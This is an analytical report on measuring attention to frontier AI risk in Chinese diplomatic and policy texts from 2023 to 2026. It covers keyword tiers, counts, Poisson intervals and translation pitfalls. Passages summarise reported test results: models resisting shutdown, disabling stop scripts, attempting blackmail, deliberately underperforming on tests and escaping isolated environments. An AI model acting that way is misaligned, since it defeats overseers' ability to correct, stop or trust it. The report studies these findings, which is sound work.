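# Measuring attention to frontier AI risk in China's international AI texts, 2023 to 2026

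## The Chinese texts, and what it means to measure attention to risk

Frontier-risk attention is how much a text discusses severe risks from the most capable AI systems, how specific it is about them, and how much priority it gives them. Researchers who follow Chinese AI policy try to measure it in speeches, diplomatic initiatives, United Nations statements and technical guidelines, because outsiders see little of the discussion behind these documents. They want to know whether Chinese attention to these risks has risen since 2023, and how to tell from the wording.

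Much of the material consists of international texts, which Chinese authors address to foreign governments or a world audience. How much attention these texts give to frontier AI risk matters to people who plan talks and agreements. For example, in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Asia Society expects the US-China dialogue on AI that Beijing announced after the May 2026 summit to begin with dangers both governments already recognise, such as cyberattack and biological misuse.

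### Frontier AI and its gravest risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models and, in some definitions, narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, used the wider definition. It counted models for bioengineering as frontier AI but excluded AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as narrow and low-risk. Its examples of general frontier models were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Newer systems overtook both long ago, so the same definition covers different models from year to year.

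Concordia AI also excluded military weapons, which is harder to do with diplomatic texts. In July 2023, for example, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, called in a single sentence for the world to prevent both risks beyond human control and killing by autonomous machines.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale. Such harm can come from misuse, in which a person uses AI destructively, for instance to develop a pathogen or attack a power grid. It can also come from loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct, limit or stop an AI system, whatever they meant it to do. Both dangers grow with a model's abilities, so writers often treat "catastrophic risks" and "frontier AI risks" as near synonyms, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) point out in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*.

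The first explicit Chinese policy scenario for loss of control dates from September 2024, when a standards committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Milder cases exist too. In *All Governances Papers*, Apollo Research compared definitions from AI with those in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Anyone who measures attention to loss of control has to decide how mild a case to count.

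### Who writes the texts

The issuers differ greatly in authority, with the Communist Party and its leaders at the top. Party plenums, which take place once or twice a year, set the government's strategic direction, and Kwan Yee Ng's *AI Policy in China* ranks their documents among the most authoritative signs of what leaders think. The July 2024 plenum proposed oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. Its resolution is meant to instruct the Chinese system, although foreigners also read it.

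Leaders also speak to foreigners directly. At Davos in January 2024, Premier Li Qiang spoke of "red lines" that AI must not cross, and on 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The official bilingual text of the keynote, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), is an unusual source. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference, that Xi's richest earlier remarks on AI came from Politburo study sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries.

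The foreign ministry writes for foreign audiences. Its texts include the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the action plan of July 2025, and statements by China's mission to the UN. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, the ministry's arms control department led the Chinese side in the first AI dialogue with Britain in May 2025. The ministry's texts present the state's official position abroad, but they impose no duties on Chinese developers.

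Regulators hold that power, above all the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet, data and AI. It has led work on binding rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Most of its work addresses Chinese companies, but in July 2026 it also issued an initiative on the global governance of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

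TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The framework is not binding, but it can lead to binding rules. Four months after the first edition, TC260 drafted a plan for the standards that would put the framework into practice (Sheehan and Singer 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*).

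The framework is hard to classify as an international or a domestic text. In the English version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), TC260 said the framework was meant to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus among governments and others. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes a full English translation. But Sheehan and Singer observe that TC260 launched the 2025 edition at a domestic cybersecurity week rather than waiting a week for the UN General Assembly, and that the first edition had already led to domestic standards. They conclude that the framework is mainly for Chinese readers, and they think this makes it more likely to reflect officials' real views. TC260 launched the 2026 edition at the same domestic event, according to the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). A study limited to texts written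 for foreigners may therefore omit some of the most detailed official writing on loss of control.

Advisers rank below the regulators. One of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is a think tank under the industry ministry that plays a central role in standards, safety testing and companies' voluntary commitments. Its reports offer informed advice but are not government decisions.

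Expert bodies are harder to classify. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, is a network of universities and state-backed institutes, including CAICT, that mainly represents China abroad. Singer and colleagues believe its leaders' claim of government support but could not establish its exact relationship with the government. The World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, is similarly hard to classify. In November 2025, a group of about 40 Chinese and foreign experts published a report there on dangers that extend even to human survival. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* notes that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety.

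Experts tend to use the strongest language. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on AI risk, collected Chinese statements from 2023 to 2026 in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The warning of human extinction in that collection comes from Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and none of the officials quoted goes as far. If researchers pool experts' statements with everyone else's, a rise in alarm may mean only that the sample includes more scientists.

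### Three Chinese words

Three words recur in the measurements:

- *Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security".
- *Kekong* (可控) means "controllable", literally "can be controlled".
- *Shikong* (失控) means "loss of control", literally "to lose control".

The first two are broad enough to cause problems when counted. They also appear together in an official set phrase that Chinese documents repeat, which translators usually translate as "safe, reliable and controllable".

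### Four senses of attention

An analyst who reports that attention has risen may have any of four things in mind.

The simplest measure is whether, and how often, a text mentions a risk. In November 2025 the State Council Information Office, which speaks for China's central government, issued a white paper on arms control that described the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals as increasingly prominent. Its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters don't mention risks from AI, so the paper counts as mentioning only chemical misuse. Concordia AI cautions against reading much into the omissions, since the government may simply have mentioned chemical risks to advertise a chemical safety workshop that China had recently co-hosted.

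Share is the proportion of a text devoted to a risk. Risk is the second of four main points in Xi's 2026 speech, and loss of control appears by name in one clause near the end. That clause follows a call to keep AI's development beneficial and another for precise, effective oversight. MIRI omits both calls when it quotes the passage, and introduces it as a warning that AI could escape human control. The words are Xi's, but someone who read only the quotation would guess that loss of control took up far more of the speech than it does.

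Specificity is how precisely a text describes the danger. Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse", an image that fits almost any worry about technology. TC260's 2026 framework has a box on reported cases, each describing behavior an engineer could test for. Some models refused an order to shut down and disabled the script meant to stop them, others noticed a test and deliberately did worse on it, and still others broke out of an isolated environment and intruded into real outside systems to raise their scores.

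Priority is where addressing a risk ranks among the writers' goals. In a 58-page report of November 2025, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control over very advanced AI as extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, and gave it "medium-low priority", below data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, though it still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Few texts rank risks so explicitly. In the 2026 framework, TC260 calls for research into shared guidelines on catastrophic AI risks, and in the same sentence names promoting AI innovation as the first priority. Analysts often have to infer priority from where a risk appears in a text. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in DigiChina's collection that safety used to come at the end of leaders' remarks on AI, or get a brief mention alongside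 other topics, and she took its more prominent place in Xi's speech as a sign of change.

An invented pair of sentences makes the difference plain:

> All countries should guard against loss of control of AI, study the causes of loss of control and exchange views on loss of control. These are questions for the distant future, and the urgent task today is to bring AI into every factory and school.

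The text mentions loss of control three times, and one of its two sentences is about the subject. It doesn't describe any specific system or event. It scores close to zero on priority because the second sentence postpones the whole matter. Counting the term alone would still rank the text above Xi's speech, which uses *shikong* ("loss of control") once.

### From text to conclusion

To get from documents to a claim about Chinese concern, researchers choose the texts, find the passages about risk, classify them, compare them over time and infer what worries the writers or the state behind them. Xi's speech is an easy choice because it is a head of state's address to a world audience and has an official English version.

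The choice of search terms affects which passages are found. The Chinese text contains *shikong* once, *kekong* twice and *anquan* nine times. Three of those nine are in a sentence about countries that overstretch national security or put their own security above that of others. A search for *shikong* alone would miss the sentence in which Xi asks for AI to stay "always under human control".

Someone then has to classify the one clause that contains *shikong*. Arcesati thinks the word probably refers to AI systems going wrong. That is a reasonable reading, but Xi describes no scenario and doesn't specify which systems or how badly they would go wrong.

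Comparison over time depends on which earlier texts are available. Arcesati knows of no earlier case in which Xi spoke of loss of control specifically for AI, though Xi had raised the danger in January 2026 about future technologies in general. The public saw only summaries of Xi's earlier study sessions on AI, so the speech may be Xi's first mention of losing control of AI, or only the first that outsiders could read.

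The last step is the weakest. Arcesati doubts that the speech establishes concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Lu sees a real change of posture but adds that as its models approach the frontier, China has more reason to show foreign audiences that it shares their fears. Singer and colleagues similarly attribute the government's backing of CnAISDA mainly to a wish to take part in global discussions. Some inferences rest on even less evidence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* suggests that an essay's author worries about loss of control, on the grounds that the essay repeats the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable".

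Even the people who draft a text may not have settled what they think. TC260's 2025 framework had more on misuse and loss of control than the 2024 edition. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that he had asked people involved what the additions meant. They told him that the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it.

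## Choosing the texts and counting the words

Researchers determine much of a keyword count's result before they run the first search, when they choose the corpus (the set of texts to analyse) and the term list (the words to search for). The count looks more objective than it is because anyone can repeat it.

The result can depend on whose texts an analyst collects. In late July 2025 the World AI Conference in Shanghai released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which has 13 points and does not mention loss of control. Experts in the city that week were much blunter, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, told the conference that AI that directs its own training could exceed people's ability to predict and control it. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned of AI misuse in chemical, biological, radiological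 and nuclear weapons. At a separate meeting just before the conference, Chinese and foreign scientists signed a statement that future systems may deceive people and escape their control. An analyst who collected only the official plan would find nothing on these dangers and would miss the experts' alarm.

The intended audience also affects which texts to count. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 is plainly meant for foreign readers. Xi announced it at the Belt and Road Forum, and within a week China's ambassador sent it to the UN Secretary-General with a covering note, the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). A corpus of texts for foreign readers leaves out the TC260 frameworks, while some researchers leave out international declarations instead.

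All four of the texts counted below have official English versions, but searching those badly distorts the counts, because translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" each time *anquan* appears.

| Search | Initiative, 2023 | Declaration, 2024 | Action Plan, 2025 | Speech, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Anquan* in the Chinese text | 6 | 12 | 18 | 9 |
| "Safety" in the English text | 0 | 8 | 11 | 1 |

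The English version of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) uses "secure" or "security" for *anquan* all six times. The English version of the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), from nine months later, mostly uses "safety". Someone who searched only the English would mistake this change in translation for new attention to AI safety among Chinese diplomats. Translators also add words. One of the 11 hits in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) comes from the phrase "AI safety risks and threats", where the Chinese has only "threat information" and no *anquan*.

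Copies of a text can inflate the count. People's Daily (2026) printed the Chinese text of Xi's speech the day after he gave it, and the foreign affairs office of Yunnan province posted it in both languages. A program that gathers pages automatically would count the speech's single use of "loss of control" once for every copy. It might also pick up the account of the event by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), which describes the group photograph and the tide on the Huangpu River as well as the speech. A count of that page would partly measure what the ministry's staff chose to report.

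### Who counts as a Chinese author

The hardest text to classify is *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which Chinese and foreign experts produced for the World Internet Conference. According to its summary, the report covers how to build a global system for AI safety and draws lessons from international governance in other fields. It includes warnings about human survival, so counting it as Chinese adds one of the most alarming texts of the period to the sample.

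The text has many Chinese connections. The World Internet Conference released it on 8 November 2025 at its summit in Wuzhen (World Internet Conference, 2025). Experts had discussed the draft in Beijing two months earlier. The contributors the conference names include people from Alibaba Cloud, CAICT and the China Internet Network Information Center, which manages the country's internet domain names.

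The World Internet Conference (2025) says on its reprint of the Action Plan that it became an international organisation, with headquarters in Beijing, in July 2022. It names six founding bodies, of which five are Chinese and the sixth is GSMA, the trade association of the world's mobile operators. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the report. The World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) also lists the Arab ICT Organization among the participating members.

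The report would be included if texts were selected by publisher and place, but not if every author had to be Chinese. It shows that a conference organised by the CAC published such warnings, but not that the Chinese state is prepared to endorse them, because no ministry adopted the text.

The decision matters more when a text is long. Suppose an expert report of 40,000 characters with 20 explicit hits (both numbers are invented) were added to four official texts that total 8,054 characters and contain one hit. The corpus would then have 21 hits, 20 of them from the report. A chart of total hits would show a jump in "Chinese" concern in the year the report was published, although nothing had changed in the official texts.

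Reports with mixed authorship are best treated as a separate class and compared with each other. A second such report may soon be available. In March 2026, more than 50 Chinese and foreign experts met in Beijing and online to discuss the outline of a report on understanding and governing frontier AI risks, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). Zeng chaired that meeting too. Comparing counts from the two reports would at least hold the publisher and one of the leaders constant.

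### Hits, rates and shares of documents

Researchers commonly use three measures. The simplest is the number of hits, *k*, which is how often a term occurs. The rate adjusts for length:

> rate per 1,000 characters = 1000*k* / *L*

Here *L* is the length of the text in characters. Characters are a better unit than words for Chinese. It has no spaces between words, so a word count depends on the software that divides the text. The last measure is the share of documents that contain the term, *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of documents that contain it and *n* is the number in the corpus.

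These measures often disagree. The Shanghai Declaration has 1,801 characters and the Action Plan 2,594. *Anquan* occurs 12 times in the first and 18 times in the second, an increase of half, but the rate hardly moves:

> 1000 × 12 / 1801 = 6.7  
> 1000 × 18 / 2594 = 6.9

*Kekong* ("controllable"), by contrast, occurs twice in each text, so the number of hits stays the same while the rate falls from 1.1 to 0.8. The share of documents containing the word is 100 percent throughout for both words.

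That share can also change while the number of hits and the rate stay the same. Suppose one year has five texts of 2,000 characters each and five explicit hits, all in one speech. The next year has five texts of the same length, with one hit in each. Both years have five hits and a rate of 0.5 per 1,000 characters, but the share of documents rises from 20 to 100 percent. Only the share shows that the language has spread from one speaker to all of them.

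The share of documents that contain a term also has a weakness, because a longer document has more chances to contain any given word. If a term turned up at random at an average rate of 0.1 per 1,000 characters, a speech of 2,000 characters would have an 18 percent chance of containing it, and a report of 40,000 characters a 98 percent chance. As long reports make up more of a corpus, the share will therefore rise even if the writers are no more worried than before.

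At best, hits and rates measure how often a text mentions a subject, and the share of documents measures how widely the subject has spread. None of them shows how specific the mentions are or how high a priority the subject is.

### A count of four leading texts

The four texts are the Global AI Governance Initiative (October 2023), the Shanghai Declaration (July 2024), the Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025) and Xi's speech at the World AI Conference (July 2026). China's submission on AI to a UN commission in November 2025 gives some independent support for this selection, because it included the first three texts in full, together with a plan for helping developing countries build AI capacity. The Chinese wording of those three comes from that submission, UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025), and the Chinese wording of the speech comes from its bilingual text. The word counts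 for the Initiative are the same in the Chinese edition published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *全球人工智能治理倡议*.

The term list has three tiers:

- **General safety words:** *anquan* (安全) and *fengxian* (风险, "risk").
- **Control words:** *kekong* (可控, "controllable") and *renlei kongzhi* (人类控制, "human control").
- **Explicit words:** *shikong* (失控, "loss of control"), *zainan* (灾难, "catastrophe"), *miejue* (灭绝, "extinction") and *shengcun fengxian* (生存风险, "existential risk").

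Every occurrence of a term counts, including those inside longer words such as *anquanxing* (安全性, "safety" as a quality). The Chinese term for "existential risk" contains the word for "risk", so it would count only in the explicit tier. Text length includes punctuation, section headings and greetings but not the title. The counts are small enough to check by hand.

| Text | Characters | *Anquan* | "Risk" | *Kekong* | "Human control" | *Shikong* | Other explicit words |
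|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, 2023 | 1,553 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Declaration, 2024 | 1,801 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action Plan, 2025 | 2,594 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech, 2026 | 2,106 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Grouped into tiers, with hits first and the rate per 1,000 characters after them, the same counts look like this:

| Text | General | Control | Explicit |
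|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, 2023 | 11 hits, 7.1 | 2 hits, 1.3 | none |
| Declaration, 2024 | 14 hits, 7.8 | 2 hits, 1.1 | none |
| Action Plan, 2025 | 22 hits, 8.5 | 2 hits, 0.8 | none |
| Speech, 2026 | 12 hits, 5.7 | 3 hits, 1.4 | 1 hit, 0.5 |
| Documents with a hit | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The three tiers of words show different trends. The rate of general safety words rises from 2023 to 2025, then falls to its lowest point in the 2026 speech. The rate of control words is lowest in 2025 and highest in 2026. The only explicit word in any of the texts is a single *shikong* in the 2026 speech, and none of them contains "catastrophe", "extinction" or "existential risk". An analyst could therefore report that attention peaked in 2025, based on the general safety words, or that it began in 2026, based on the explicit words.

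The control and explicit hits are few enough to read one by one.

| Text | Chinese context | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | 安全性、可靠性、**可控**性、公平性 | "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable" |
| Initiative | 确保人工智能始终处于**人类控制**之下 | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |
| Declaration | 安全性、可靠性、**可控**性和公平性 | "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" |
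| Declaration | 确保人工智能技术的安全**可控**可靠 | "safety, controllability and reliability of AI technologies" |
| Action Plan | 安全性、可靠性、**可控**性和公平性 | "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness" |
| Action Plan | 发展导向、安全**可控** | "ensuring safety and controllability" |
| Speech | 确保安全**可控** | "ensure that AI is secure and controllable" |
| Speech | 确保人工智能始终处于**人类控制**之下 | "ensure that AI is always under human control" |
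| Speech | 确保人工智能安全、可靠、**可控** | "safe, secure and controllable" |
| Speech | 防范**失控**的措施 | "measures to forestall loss of control" |

The rows contain much less new information than the totals suggest. All seven uses of *kekong* belong to a formula that also includes *anquan*, so the second tier partly counts the same phrases as the first. Three of the seven come from one nearly fixed list of four qualities: safety, reliability, controllability and fairness.

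The Chinese wording of the "human control" clause is identical in 2023 and 2026, although the translations differ slightly. Xi's call to keep AI always under human control therefore repeats the Initiative. On this term list, only the clause about loss of control is new in 2026.

The zero counts for the two texts in between leave out some related statements. The Declaration has a passage on using AI to prevent AI risks "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision", which is close to human control but contains none of the listed terms. The Action Plan has no similar passage, but Premier Li Qiang argued at the conference where it was released that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI, whose staff attended. The organisers never published Li's full remarks, so the terms in them can't be counted.

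### How little one hit can prove

A change from zero hits to one sounds like a beginning, and a change from one to three like a surge. Both can easily be chance. Statisticians often describe rare, scattered events with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of seeing *k* events when the expected number is μ:

> P(*k*) = e^(−μ) μ^*k* / *k*!

The usual 95% interval leaves out values of μ so high that a count as low as the one observed, or lower, would occur less than 2.5% of the time. It also leaves out values so low that a count as high as the one observed, or higher, would be equally rare. For one hit, the upper limit is about 5.6, the solution to e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025, and the lower limit is about 0.03, the solution to 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025.

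| Hits observed | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 12 | 6.2 to 21.0 |
| 22 | 13.8 to 33.3 |

The interval for one hit overlaps heavily with the interval for three. If four hits fall at random into two texts of equal length, the second text will get three or four of them about 31 percent of the time (5 in 16). So even when nothing has changed, the second text will often show at least three times as many hits as the first, and a fall of that size is equally likely.

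The same reasoning applies to the single *shikong*. The four texts total 8,054 characters, and the speech accounts for 2,106 of them. If the word were equally likely to appear anywhere, a single occurrence would be in the speech 26 percent of the time. Two occurrences would both be in the speech about 7 percent of the time, and all three of three occurrences would be there less than 2 percent of the time.

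The general words have far more hits, but they don't establish a change either, so the apparent decline in 2026 is no firmer than the apparent rise. General words fell from 22 hits in the Action Plan to 12 in the speech, or from 8.5 to 5.7 per 1,000 characters. However, the intervals overlap, running from 5.3 to 12.8 for the plan and from 2.9 to 10.0 for the speech.

The arithmetic behind the interval assumes that hits fall independently, at a steady rate, in texts drawn at random from a larger supply. That assumption is false here. An analyst picked these four texts because they were prominent, and there is no larger supply of Xi's World AI Conference speeches for 2026. The texts also aren't independent of one another. Cai (2024) writes in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* that the Declaration was meant to extend the Initiative and put its principles into practice,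 and its drafters reused whole phrases from the Initiative.

Hits also cluster. Seven of the 18 uses of *anquan* in the Action Plan are in its tenth point. Clustered counts vary more than the Poisson formula allows, so an accurate interval would be even wider.

The interval is useful because it shows how weak a claim about a *rate* would be, even under generous assumptions. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that Chinese concern lies within it, and it doesn't cover errors from a poor term list or a lopsided corpus. The count itself is not in doubt, since anyone can open the speech and find exactly one *shikong*.

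Official drafters choose their words with care, so a single new phrase in a head of state's address may matter a great deal. This is a good reason to treat the phrase as an event. Arcesati's point in DigiChina's collection, that the phrase seems new for Xi on AI, is an example. The claim depends on a search through Xi's earlier remarks, so one counterexample would refute it, and a rate wouldn't make it stronger.

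### Speeches, plans and the missing baseline

The four texts also differ in kind. The Action Plan is a detailed list of tasks on subjects ranging from data centres to water use. Its tenth point covers risk testing, the sharing of threat information, emergency response and research to make AI systems easier to interpret. None of these proposals contains an explicit word from the term list. Xi's speech does contain such a word, but much of it is about other subjects, including the history of technology since the steam engine and 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. A count of concrete safety measures would rank the plan above the speech.

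Counting characters by heading gives yet another ranking. The Declaration's section on AI safety takes up 453 characters, or 25 percent of the text. The tenth point of the Action Plan takes up 239 characters, or 9 percent, and Xi's point about risk takes up 155 characters, or 7 percent. The Initiative has no safety heading. By this measure, the share given to safety fell as the explicit language appeared. But the measure overstates the Declaration's attention to frontier risk, because its safety section is largely about data protection, hacking, disinformation and crime.

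The Initiative and the Declaration both call for joint efforts to stop terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups from misusing AI. The later Action Plan and speech warn against misuse in general terms but don't name any of these groups. Terrorist misuse is one route to catastrophe, so a term list could reasonably have focused on dangerous actors. Such a list would have shown a decline over the same years in which the count of *shikong* rose from zero to one.

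The texts also differ in who issued them. The Declaration came out of a conference whose hosts included the foreign ministry, the CAC and the Shanghai government, according to Huanqiu's *推动人工智能共治共享,世界需要“中国方案”* (2024). The foreign ministry published the Action Plan on its website, but Concordia AI points out that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government. The 2026 text is the president's own, and Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, notes that Xi had never before attended the conference in person. Dividing by length corrects only for length. With one text per year, the date, genre and speaker all change together, and no formula can separate their effects.

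A better design would follow one genre over time. The opening speeches at the World AI Conference, which Li gave in 2024 and 2025 and Xi gave in 2026, are an obvious choice. Concordia AI found very similar messages on safety, capacity building and cooperation in Li's two speeches, which suggests that little changed before 2026. But that judgement is based partly on a speech that only the audience heard in full.

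China's UN statements would make another series, with an earlier starting point. Ambassador Zhang Jun warned of risks beyond human control three months before the Initiative. In the passage that MIRI quotes, he also asked that mankind keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". Any reader would class that as a statement about loss of control, whatever the exact Chinese words. If the corpus included it, the explicit language would begin in 2023, and Xi's clause would show the president taking up a concern that an ambassador had already voiced.

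## Where keyword counts mislead

Zhang Jun's remark about a stop button is probably a false negative, because it is about the risk but a search for *shikong* could easily miss it. A false positive is a hit on a passage about something else. Both are common in searches of Chinese AI texts. False positives inflate the count, but they distort its trend only if their share of hits changes from year to year.

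### *Anquan* and content control

In early 2026 the CAC's website carried a commentary on new rules to make digital services easier for foreign visitors. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) reprints most of it in Chinese. The commentary recommends AI for translation and consumer services, so a search for official texts that mention AI would include it. One of its points uses *anquan* 11 times, two more than Xi's whole speech at the World AI Conference. Seven of those uses refer to network or data security and four to security in general, but none refers to a dangerous AI system.

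The keyword count overstates attention here, and the bias is hard to remove. Excluding compounds such as "data security" (数据安全) would drop seven of the hits but leave four that are just as irrelevant. Counting only the full phrase 人工智能安全 ("AI safety" or "AI security") is stricter, but Chinese institutions also use that phrase for content control. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, describes an industry alliance's "AI Safety Benchmark", which tests models for content security, data security and ethics to help keep them compliant.

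Content security includes keeping politically sensitive material out of a model's answers. Sheehan and Singer call controlling such content the core driver of China's binding AI rules to date. Testers can describe this material in the same terms as a newly discovered danger. CAICT and the company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 model and found that 6 percent of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. They labelled this a "new type of content security risk", according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI.

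Even the most alarming texts contain keyword hits unrelated to frontier risk. The expert report for the World Internet Conference warns of threats to human survival, but its Chinese edition also uses *anquan* for the security of computing power (算力安全) in a sentence about fragile supply chains.

ChinAI and Concordia AI translate the ambiguous term *anquan* as "safety/security." An analyst counting keywords can treat *anquan* as a measure of general safety talk, then read a random sample of hits from each year and report what share concerns severe AI risks.

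### *Kekong* and control over technology

At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi called for AI hardware and basic software that are 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable"), according to the official summary. The phrase means China should control the technology so that foreign suppliers can't cut it off. Later in the summary, Xi asked for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". A search for *kekong* ("controllable") counts both, although the first is about industrial policy and only the second is about how AI systems behave.

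In its 2025 framework, TC260 used "controllability" in yet another way, to describe a chatbot's output. In a passage on safety guardrails, it said that filters on a model's inputs and outputs ensure the "controllability, compliance, and safety" of generated content.

A plain search for "controllable" (可控, *kekong*) also counts "uncontrollable" (不可控), because the second word contains the first. CAICT's 2026 report uses 不可控 for the behaviour of models whose new abilities nobody predicted. An analyst would want to find that passage, but the search counts it with the reassuring stock phrases.

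These uses mostly inflate the count. An analyst can exclude 自主可控, move 不可控 to the list of explicit risk words, and note what is meant to be controllable in each remaining hit. This is manageable because the four leading texts contain only seven hits in total.

### *Shikong* with a different object

Counts of *shikong* (loss of control) can also mislead, although the word looks like a safer choice because it is rarer and more alarming. It has no settled definition in Chinese when applied to AI, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). In it, the legal scholar Li Qiang proposes that loss of control occurs when a system fails to operate as people intended, or when people can't effectively supervise it and intervene. The first half of this definition is so broad that, read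 literally, it would cover a chatbot that gets a date wrong.

"Loss of control" can also refer to control over something other than AI. One of the risks in TC260's 2025 framework is "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". TC260 explains that a model's training data include basic weapons science, which extremists and terrorists could use the model to acquire. People would cause the harm in this case, and Sheehan and Singer accordingly discuss the passage as misuse, separately from loss of human control over advanced AI.

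The framework's most vivid description of runaway AI, in which a system copies itself and competes with humans for control, does not contain *shikong*. Its heading uses 脱离人类控制, "slipping out of human control". If the framework contained only this passage and the one about misuse, a search for *shikong* would find only the misuse passage. The total of one would be the correct number of passages about runaway AI, but the search would have found the wrong passage. Elsewhere in the framework, TC260 does use *shikong* for risks that could threaten human survival, so the search term still has some use.

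Relabelling can also make attention appear to rise. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* recounts that the framework's 2024 edition already covered AI that helps malicious actors obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, among its risks of application. TC260 called this misuse of dual-use technology at the time. A year later it put *shikong* in the heading, which added a keyword hit for a danger it had already described.

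Press coverage is no more reliable as a guide to classification. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a China Daily article (Jiang, 2025), puts the weapons passage under the subheading "Preventing loss of control" and the passage on self-aware AI under "Derivative societal risks". Anyone who relied on those subheadings would put each passage in the other's category.

Keyword counts can also miss relevant passages. CAICT's 2026 report describes experiments in which models refused to shut down, including OpenAI's o3, which refused in 7 of 100 tests. It also describes a model that tried to blackmail testers to avoid a shutdown. That paragraph uses 不可控 but not *shikong*, which appears earlier in a brief list of systemic problems. A search for *shikong* would therefore find the list but not the experiments. Summaries can omit even the listed item. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research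 Report (CAICT 2025)*, which covers the same report, mentions "value alignment lapses" from the list but leaves out the next item, technology out of control.

Analysts can correct for this by recording who loses control of what in each hit. The weapons passage belongs in a count of catastrophic risk but not of loss of control. Analysts should also search for refusal to shut down (拒绝关闭), self-replication (自我复制) and competition for control (争夺控制权).

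### Set phrases

Repeated formulas can make one decision look like many separate expressions of concern. After the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to always remain under human control, Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui made the same point at the British AI safety summit that November. Premier Li Qiang did so at Davos in January 2024, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi at China's annual political meetings that March, according to Concordia AI. TC260 copied the Initiative's clause verbatim into its 2025 framework. CAICT opened its report on AI risk governance, *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), with another of the Initiative's formulas, the list of safety, reliability, controllability and fairness, and credited the Initiative to Xi.

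A count would record six or more hits from several institutions. These hits are evidence that officials know the approved wording and are disciplined about using it, but not that each speaker weighed the danger separately. The count therefore overstates independent concern, although repetition does confirm that a position still stands.

When nearly everyone uses a phrase, its absence is more surprising than its presence. Information theory measures the surprise of an event with probability *p* in bits:

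> surprise = −log₂ *p*

Suppose, hypothetically, that a phrase appears in 95 percent of comparable texts. One more appearance then carries 0.07 bits of information, and ten appearances in independent texts carry 0.74 bits in total. A single absence carries 4.3 bits, which makes it almost six times as surprising as the ten appearances combined.

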